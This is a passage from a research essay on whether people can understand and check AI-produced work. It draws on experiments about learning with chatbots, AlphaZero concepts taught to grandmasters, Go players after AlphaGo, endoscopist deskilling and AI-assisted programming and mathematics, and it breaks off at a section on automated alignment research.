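Some physicists are content with results that work without an explanation. The theorist David Sutherland, quoted in Malone's *AI's black box problem*, considers it more important to be able to reproduce an AI system's results than to interpret them. Admir Greljo, another theorist, argues that people could verify the work of a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, write that astronomers once said relying heavily on computer simulations was not real theory, but later accepted it while continuing to check the simulations against observations. They think opaque AI models may come to be accepted in the same way.

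How far this can go depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that a device works in all of *n* independent trials. The highest failure rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with that record, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large *n* gives p ≈ 3/n. A drug that causes no case of some side effect in 3,000 patients could still cause it in one patient in 1,000. After ten successful trials, the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Even a circuit that worked on all ten of Thompson's proposed chips would leave a good deal of doubt about the eleventh. The ten chips would also have helped to select the circuit, so a fair test would need ten others.

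The formula assumes that the trials resemble the cases people will meet later. Thompson's 250,000 evaluations did not meet this assumption, and neither did the early detector simulations, which measured sensitivity only at certain frequencies. A large drug trial can sample the ways human bodies differ, and bodies change little between the trial and the drug's later use. Someone still has to judge which differences matter, but knowledge of the general subject can be enough for that, without knowledge of the particular design. The physicists who caught the heat noise, for example, did not yet need to know how their detectors worked.

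How much doubt is tolerable depends on the consequences of failure. A laboratory can throw away a wireless chip that does not work and make another, and a doctor can stop a drug. A gravitational-wave observatory is much harder to replace, so it makes sense to spend months explaining a design before building it. Krenn and colleagues say their designs still need detailed study of how well operators could control them and how lost light would affect them.

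Particle physicists can test some of their algorithms more thoroughly than others. Physicists searching for the Higgs boson at CERN trained algorithms to pick out the signals that theory predicted. Malone cites a review which found that, without machine learning, the measurements would have needed between 15 and 125 per cent more data for the same sensitivity. Because the physicists knew what the signal should look like, they could test the algorithms on simulated examples and count how many they missed. They now also use algorithms that learn what ordinary collisions look like and flag anything unusual. In 2024 the ATLAS team at CERN reported that one such search had found nothing significant. Physicists can measure how often such an algorithm misses the new particles they have thought of, but not how often it misses others. People overseeing a new AI system have the same problem when they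 use a lie detector that no one can explain.

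## Controlled experiments on what people learn from AI's work

The physicists who took their detector designs apart learned something from them, but nobody knows what they would have learned by spending those months designing detectors themselves. To answer such questions, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who work without AI, and a test that everyone takes unaided. Comparisons without these controls can mislead. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than on supervised exams that didn't. The students may have become dependent on AI, but exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so nobody can tell how much of the gap AI caused.

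### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. They gave 26 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot that could see their code and write complete solutions. All 52 could search the web and had 35 minutes to write two short programs, a timer that prints a message every second while other code runs and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find bugs, say what pieces of code do and explain the ideas behind Trio.

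The programmers who had the chatbot averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and the others about 65 per cent. The paper's figure for the gap is 17 per cent, but 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 per cent. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical programmer without the chatbot did better than roughly three-quarters of those who had it. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, all of them completed both programs, and four of the others did not.

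Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see where the difference came from. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the median chatbot user ran into one. Some of these errors taught people how Trio works. For example, Python warns programmers who call certain Trio functions without "await", and to fix this they have to learn how the library runs its tasks. The scores differed most on the debugging questions, which test the skill people most need when checking AI-written code.

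The chatbot users also differed greatly from one another. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of them by how they had used it:

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
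| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than the programmers who had no chatbot. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33 per cent. Typing out the chatbot's code by hand was no better than pasting it in. The high scorers all tried to understand what they were using.

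But the programmers chose how to use the chatbot. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, and some of the groups are tiny. Anthropic, which ran the programme that funded the study, says in its summary that the analysis does not show these habits caused the scores. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations or only for code.

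Keeping a comparison group from using AI is also difficult. In two early trials, 25 to 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin changed recruitment platforms and checked the recordings.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or computers. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to practise with only their books and notes, with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a tutor built on the same model. The tutor's instructions included teachers' solutions to each exercise and lists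 of common mistakes, and told it to give hints and not answers.

In practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than students with textbooks, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. So the tutor's hints prevented the harm, but the tutor group did not learn measurably more than the textbook group, despite scoring much higher in practice.

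An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why the plain chatbot did harm. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 per cent of the time, so the harm might have come from its mistakes. Students did much worse in practice on the exercises that the chatbot tended to get wrong. But its reasoning errors, by far the most common kind, made little difference to how students did on the matching exam questions. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and had not done the thinking that practice is for. The evidence for this is imperfect, because on exercises that the chatbot always got right, the estimated harm was smaller and could have been due to chance.

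Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also found that after working with AI, people did worse on their own and gave up sooner. The researchers contrast AI systems with a good mentor, who sometimes puts a learner's growth ahead of quick results.

Other researchers found the opposite in a supervised experiment. Undergraduates wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI, then took a test unaided. Those who had been allowed AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher and were still ahead a week later. AI changed their essays little at the time, but a week later they wrote better ones on their own. Students who had used AI to explain concepts improved most, while those who had used it to produce text lost their advantage once they no longer had it. As with Shen and Tamkin's programmers, whether AI helps or harms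 learning seems to depend a good deal on whether people use it to get an explanation or the finished work.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

In all of these experiments, people learned things that others already knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people ideas found only in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

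AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, and a search then looks ahead through possible moves and picks the best continuation. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that could explain why it preferred one continuation to another. They represented a concept as a vector *v*, another list of numbers, which gives each position a score. The concept might explain AlphaZero's choice if, at every step *t*, the position in the continuation it chose scores at least as high as the position in one it rejected:

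v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's numbers for the two positions. Many vectors meet these conditions, so the method takes the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. Nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

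Most of the resulting vectors were useless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** For each concept, they collected other positions that met the same conditions. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A concept was teachable if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
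- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between human grandmasters. If not, they assumed that people might already know the idea. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve 12 or 16 chess puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles went together. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from none out of 12 to five, while another went from six out of 16 to seven out of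 15.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, but Black's pawn move had exposed the king, so White stood better. White would have been losing if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of the four afterwards.

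The results are weak evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed level on three. If studying made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight would be improvements about one time in 18. Only four grandmasters took part, and none tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. Since a correct answer meant AlphaZero's move, they may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for surprising ideas. They could have tested it by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in random positions, a comparison they did make with the neural network student.

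If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned something that nobody can fully put into words. Schut and colleagues write that it is "not immediately clear" what exactly the positions for one concept have in common. Avigad defines understanding as a set of abilities, and by that definition the grandmasters would have understood more than before. But they could have explained the idea to a sceptic only by showing more examples.

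In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 118 people discuss with a language model how to solve a problem, then work out the solution alone. People tended to do better after talking to models with higher benchmark scores, but there were clear exceptions, so an AI system's skill is an unreliable guide to how much people will learn from it.

### Feeling that one understands

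Illusions of understanding appeared in several of these experiments. The Turkish students who had used the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used the tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had not. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high achievers were too optimistic. Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged themselves more accurately. Those without AI correctly said that they had learned more, and some of the chatbot users admitted to feeling "lazy" or to having gaps in their understanding.

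Some experiments measure little besides people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show how an AI model reaches its decisions. When a language model explained the charts, people rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher. The experiment did not test whether they could use the charts any better, so the explanations may have increased their understanding or only their confidence.

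*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes an experiment that measured people's understanding of a model. The researchers randomly assigned people to get no explanation or one of three kinds. The first listed how much each factor had counted, the second gave a single change that would have altered the model's decision, such as a particular higher income, and the third gave a range of such changes. Only people who saw the ranges showed significant gains over the comparison group in both understanding and trust. So the type of explanation matters, and a plausible one may teach people nothing they can use.

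*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Microsoft Research, 2026) tested how well people find errors when they check the work of AI agents. With the existing display, which listed everything an agent had done, people missed small errors with serious consequences. The researchers then built a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

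Shaw and Nave found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. They used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. These participants were more confident than those without the chatbot, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

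Other researchers gave people a model chosen because it usually got the questions wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that 9 per cent of these people's answers were right, compared with 27 per cent among people without AI. People with the model admitted that they did not know only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent without AI. Paying people for accuracy raised the AI group's figures only to 16 per cent right and 8 per cent admitting ignorance. Few people would knowingly rely on such a bad model, but the experiment rules out the explanation that people were sensibly trusting a reliable tool.

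### Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

An explanation can help a reader notice that an answer is wrong, or it can persuade the reader to accept the wrong answer. To test which happens, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students to make 3,855 diagnoses with advice from an AI system. Adding an explanation made the students 4.3 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right and 4.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made the students trust the advice more whether it was right or wrong.

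Suppose that an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time. Explanations would then raise the average accuracy of its users by about 3.4 points (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6). That might please a hospital, but an overseer whose job is to catch the rare failure would do worse than without explanations. As the AI system becomes more reliable, the average benefit of explanations grows, but they do just as much harm in the cases where the system is wrong.

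Researchers who gave people other kinds of help from AI also found that people gained more when it was right than when it was wrong:

| Experiment | What people could use | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | An explanation, in addition to the advice | +4.3 points | −4.6 points |
| Shaw and Nave | A chatbot, if they chose to ask it | +25 points | −15 points |
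| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) | The model's two likeliest answers | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (could be chance) |

The last experiment is the most relevant to oversight because its figures come from 122 questions on which the model had little confidence, the kind developers might send to people. The model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people two answers instead of one should have encouraged them to think, and it did no measurable harm, but they still adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

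*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. People who saw only an AI system's answers got 48.5 per cent right, while those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent right. People with explanations accepted more of the system's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, though they still corrected fewer than half of its errors. The published figures are consistent with the system being right on 60 per cent of the questions. If so, people who saw explanations did better than the system alone, and people who saw only its answers did worse.

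The results for the law-school questions and the diagnoses may differ so much because explanations were easier to check on the law-school questions. An LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge the argument, so a careful person can check the explanation against the text. A medical student who reads that a certain symptom points to a certain disease has to know already whether that is true. If this is right, explanations help people catch errors when they can check the explanation, and mainly persuade them when they can't. Explanations would then give overseers the least help with the work they understand poorly.

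Questioning an AI system may not help much either. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people discussed questions with an older chatbot, GPT-3.5, before answering. The researchers found no evidence that these people were more accurate than the chatbot alone. They also examined 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the chatbot's original guess was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation and had not clearly contradicted itself afterwards, so a simple count would have credited the people with catching those errors.

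A wrong explanation can also do harm after the work is finished. In an image-sorting experiment, people given incorrect AI explanations picked up faulty ways of reasoning and used them later when they worked alone. Overseers who learn from an AI system's mistaken account of its results could become worse at judging later results, even when they work without AI.

### From textbook skills to results that nobody understood before

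Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, and even the Turkish students had only four sessions. The participants were nearly all novices in what they were learning, apart from four of the best chess players in the world. In every experiment, someone knew the right answer or had a machine reliable enough to supply it.

The biggest difference between this experiment and new research is that the exercises had known answers. The hint-giving tutor worked because teachers who understood each exercise had written its solution into the tutor's instructions. Nobody could do that for the thirteen statements in Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof that are supported only by a computer's check. An AI system could write the hints itself, but people would have no independent way to check them. The plain chatbot in the same experiment, which had no solutions from teachers, gave wrong answers about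 half the time. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, but no one knows how often they make mistakes when explaining results at the limit of their abilities.

Experts may lose less understanding than novices. A number theorist who reads an AI-written proof already knows the surrounding theory, has often failed at similar problems, and can spend weeks on it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had no such background in Trio and no reason to care about it after the hour ended. But Shen and Tamkin think their experiment underestimates the loss, because asking a chatbot a question takes a little thought, and newer agents can do the entire task without such questions. Several other experiments also used models that are now years old.

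The finding most likely to carry over to research is that people learn less when they get a solution without working through the problem. It appeared among school students, undergraduates and programmers, and mathematicians who digest AI-written proofs describe much the same thing. The sizes of the effects will probably not carry over, so the quiz on Trio doesn't show that researchers who rely on AI will understand 15 points less of their field. An experiment lasting an hour also cannot show whether skilled professionals lose ability over months or years.

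None of these experiments measured whether working with AI changed how well people could judge later AI work. Shen and Tamkin came close by including questions about debugging and reading code, skills people need to check AI-written code. But their quiz was about the library the programmers had just used, and they did not have the programmers review AI-written code at a later date.

Researchers have measured how well people judge AI work, but without varying how those people learned. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. Each person had six tasks, of which two contained a subtle defect, two an obvious one, and two none. People who rated their own Python skills higher oversaw the agents more effectively, but people with more experience using AI agents did not. The study was small, and self-rated skill may correlate with other advantages. Still, it gives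 some reason to doubt that overseers will become good at judging AI systems just by using them a lot.

An experiment on overseers would have to combine the two designs. Researchers would give one group verified AI results to use and have another spend the same time working out why the results hold. Some weeks later, both groups would review new work by a stronger AI system, containing planted errors. Each group would do this once with AI help and once without, so the researchers could see whether working results had improved aided judgement and what had happened to unaided judgement.

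## Observations and surveys of professions that already rely on AI

Researchers have to study professions that already use strong AI to learn how years of working with it affect skilled people. They usually compare the same profession before and after AI arrived, so other changes during those years also affect the results. Go players have the longest record and the most encouraging one.

### Go players after AlphaGo

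In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. From early 2017, players could download strong programs and study with them at home. Tournaments forbid using these programs during play, so the game records show what professionals can do unaided.

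Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. A smaller gap between the two meant a better move. By this measure, professional play stayed at about the same level until 2016 and then improved. Players also made more novel moves, which nobody in the records had played in the same situation, and those moves became more likely to be good.

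The measure rewards agreement with a program, so a player who copies the program's moves without understanding them will score well. But the programs are so much stronger than people that agreeing with them is a fair sign of playing well. The scores don't show whether the players know why the moves are good. Shin and colleagues report tests that suggest players had not simply memorised the answers, and other researchers have since examined both sides of the question.

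### Memorised openings and learned reasons

The case that Go players are memorising AI's moves is strongest in the opening. Over centuries, players worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki, that leave both sides about equally well placed. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, traced the first eight moves in each corner through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. After AI programs arrived, the old favourites soon fell out of use. One sequence that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7 per cent of those played. The combined share of the four most common sequences had been 8 to 13 per cent for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 per cent.

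Choi and colleagues also measured concentration by adding up the squares of each sequence's share of play, a standard index that equals 1/*n* when *n* sequences are equally common. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally common sequences to 20. The new sequences were better balanced than the old ones, which improved the quality of play.

The strongest players changed most. In 2021 the ten most common sequences made up 66.8 per cent of the sequences used by the top tenth of players and 52.6 per cent of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs rate moves without explaining them, so only very good players can work out what a recommended move is for and how to follow it up. They may be right, but memorising would explain the figures just as well, since the best players also have the most to gain from hours of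 preparation.

Players can memorise only the early part of a game, because the number of possible positions soon becomes too large. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard sequences and more on the later stages, where they have to think for themselves.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied those later stages by measuring how much different parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo, a free Go program, to estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas shifted together. The strengths of these links form a matrix, and they call its largest eigenvalue the tension of the position. Two groups joined by a link of strength *w* have a tension of *w*, while three groups, each linked to the other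 two with strength *w*, have a tension of 2*w*. High tension means that a player cannot settle one fight without affecting several others.

Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional games from each four-year period since 1980. The total peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, as the programs do. But they still make mistakes more often as fights pile up in the middle of the game, while the programs do not, so they seem to have taken up the style faster than they have learned to manage it.

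Superhuman programs cannot have caused all of this change. Tension began rising around 2008, when the best programs still needed large head starts to beat professionals. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with the first programs of a new type, but professionals had little to learn from such weak opponents. Several of the tournaments in the sample also began or ended during those decades, which changed the mix of players. AlphaGo and its successors probably account for the later surge but not the whole trend.

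*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that Go players improved once they could see the AI's reasoning, but not when they could see only its moves. This reasoning consists of the continuations a program considers and its estimate of who would win each one. The program doesn't explain in words why a move is good, but a player can try different moves and see how the program punishes them, as often as necessary, which comes close to questioning an expert. The study compares two periods, so the players may simply have needed more time.

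Go players can put some of what they learned from AI into words. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, says that players learned from AI to break off any standard sequence as soon as a move elsewhere is worth more. A player who has grasped this can apply it in a position no program has analysed. Morse adds that KataGo is much better for teaching than earlier programs because it estimates the score in points as well as the chance of winning, and people judge a game in points.

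A forum post by Srdja Matovic cites a February 2026 MIT Technology Review article, which reported that top Go players have not worked out the principles behind AI programs' moves and learn them by "gut feeling". The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had a similar experience. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train by reproducing the programs' moves, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jinseo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37 per cent of the time. Many fans find the resulting openings repetitive.

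### A match in July 2026

Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in July 2026, with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He lost the first and won the other two. In the second game he chose one of the longest and most complicated joseki, which fills a whole corner. Morse explains that KataGo played as if no opponent could find the right moves in such a complicated sequence, but Shin Jinseo had memorised them from KataGo beforehand. He also chose that joseki because, with a big head start, he wanted the board to fill up quickly so that KataGo had less room to catch up.

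Shin Jinseo won the third game by 11.5 points, which Morse calls "absolutely absurd", since professionals with the same head start lose about nine out of ten fast games against another strong program. The time limits helped him, though. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Shin had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during his turn. After years of study with such programs, the best player in the world can beat one with an 18-point head start and more time to think, but nobody expects him to win on equal terms.

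Players also failed to notice a serious weakness in the program they were studying. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to defeat KataGo. It played ordinary Go badly but won nearly every game by exploiting KataGo's tendency to misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. Professionals had used such programs daily for years and become better at Go without learning where the programs fail, and overseers need both kinds of knowledge. Once the second program had exposed the weakness, however, people understood it easily, and a strong amateur learned to exploit it and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

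### Why Go may be an easy case

Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A player can get a reliable evaluation of a move within seconds and play out the consequences. A game lasts a few hundred moves, so a player can go through all of it in an afternoon. Leading professionals earn more than $100,000 a year in prize money. They must play without the program, so they lose games if they have not understood what they studied. The rules have not changed either, so what a player learned in 2018 is still true.

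Research on AI systems has few of these advantages. An overseer who accepts a mistaken argument that a system is safe may not find out for months, and the next system may behave differently. Overseers also seldom have to work without AI, so they have less reason to maintain their skills and fewer chances to notice a decline. Go shows that experts can learn a great deal from a system whose workings they cannot inspect, but not that they will do so when nothing tests them.

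### Endoscopists working without the AI

The best-known evidence of the opposite effect comes from a study of doctors in Poland. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, whether a doctor had AI depended on the date of the appointment. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

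| Examinations | Patients | Patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than before, a fall of about a fifth. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

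The drop could have causes other than lost skill. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were much busier, and tired or hurried doctors see less. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. In trials, these systems usually raise detection, yet doctors using AI in the second period found fewer adenomas than the same doctors had found before without it (bottom row of the table). Something therefore lowered the results with AI as well as without it. It could have been the workload, or a decline in the doctors' own watchfulness, since they steer the camera and make the decisions in both cases. Data from similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped to tell these apart, but the researchers had none.

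Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over thousands of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to being prompted by AI become less attentive without it. If so, the skill may still be there and might return with practice. Either way, a patient examined without AI is worse off. An overseer whose checking tools stopped working would face the same problem.

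### Programmers and the code they did not write

Software projects keep detailed records of who changed what but seldom record whether anybody could explain the code, so researchers have mostly had to infer this from how much trouble the code caused later.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing the Technical Debt and Maintenance Burden*, studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors produced more. Their code needed more reworking, and the experienced developers at the centre of each project did this work. Those developers reviewed 6.5 per cent more code and wrote 19 per cent less of their own.

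*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool that can edit a whole program, with similar projects that had not. This is a stronger design than the endoscopy study's, because both groups went through the same months. The adopters worked much faster at first, but the gain faded. Automatic checkers raised more warnings about their code, and the code became more complex and stayed so, which later slowed the projects down. Complex code is harder to follow, so this is indirect evidence that the developers came to understand their own projects less well. Newer agents can repair code as well as write it, so a team that uses them might come to understand a program less well without any slowdown to reveal it.

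Developers' own accounts are more direct but less reliable, because people judge their own understanding badly. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Some worried that they were losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. In a survey from the autumn of 2026, one mathematician whose research consists largely of programming estimated that AI had made their work dozens or hundreds of times more efficient. They also described receiving large amounts of unnecessary code that they were "unable to review", and a depressing "feeling of losing control".

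### More papers on fewer topics

Publication records cover far more people but give even less evidence of what those people understand. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences for those that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

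The individual gains are hard to interpret, because scientists who take up AI early may be more ambitious, better funded or already working in a fashionable field. Such differences don't explain the narrowing of research topics as easily, since ambitious scientists could just as well have spread across more topics. One likely cause is that AI methods need plenty of data, which draws scientists to questions for which data already exist.

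Narrowing does not have to mean worse understanding. Go players' openings became far less varied while their play improved. But Go players all study the same game, whereas science is divided among specialists. If fewer people work on the less popular topics, fewer will be able to notice when an AI-produced result about one of them is wrong.

### Who will learn to understand the proofs

In mathematics, the question is now whether young people will stay long enough to acquire the knowledge. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. When asked, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone down over the last couple of months.

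The survey measures mood more than departures, since some of the people whose chances of staying fell may still be very likely to stay. The three MIT mathematicians who ran it call it an informal "temperature check". They passed the questionnaire around through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Almost everybody answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and their views may have changed since.

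The written answers describe how training could suffer even for those who stay. One student now sometimes asks AI to digest an argument, and finds that each time they skip the struggle "it gets harder next time". Another compares an AI-written proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. They could walk across and trust every plank, but had never touched the rock below and could not say why the bridge had to be there. A third gets more suggestions than ever but has missed obvious ideas because AI had not listed them.

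Others are learning more. One respondent understands papers much faster because AI answers most questions without the wait for an adviser. Another, who was never mainly interested in being first, wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

Several answers are about incentives, which could matter more than individual study habits. One student avoids AI to learn, but sees others who use it publish more and expects them to look better to employers. Another says that an adviser expects heavy use, which leaves less time for learning things slowly. One person got a first paper and a mentor from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student had handed over. AI could do that calculation now. Another fears that a university will choose $2,000 worth of computing over a postdoc at $40,000 a year.

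Established mathematicians have less reason to worry. Daniel Litt, who helped check the unit distance proof, told Scientific American that his job would not change at all if he had a library containing every possible proof, because "the job now is to try to understand things" (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). But new mathematicians would have to be trained to understand those proofs, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, has stopped taking graduate students because he could not guarantee them a career in research, according to *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026). Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, holds that people come to understand an argument by writing it up themselves and that reading cannot replace this.

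In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes a problem they posed in 2015 and never managed to solve. A colleague from a neighbouring field gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which produced a proof of more than seven pages in about an hour. The proof was in the computer scientist's own area, but they could not see the idea behind it or keep all its notation in mind. Proving the result from scratch seemed easier, and the new proof took two pages and established something slightly stronger.

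The AI's proof helped by showing which way the answer went. The rest came from years of proving related results, and the researcher doubts they would have put in those years if they could have pressed a button and waited an hour instead.

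## AI systems that do alignment research, and whether their overseers become better judges

Alignment researchers have a special reason to understand AI-produced results, because they may use those results to train and judge the next generation of AI systems. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on an open alignment problem with almost no human direction. They call these agents automated alignment researchers. One of the five authors is Jan Leike, whose 2022 plan relied on AI systems to do research that people could evaluate with AI help.

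### A weak teacher and a strong student

Once AI systems know more than people, people will have to train them with judgements that are sometimes wrong. To study this problem today, researchers use a small model in place of the people. The small model, or "teacher", labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the researchers train a stronger "student" model on those labels. They want the student to learn the intended task without copying the teacher's errors.

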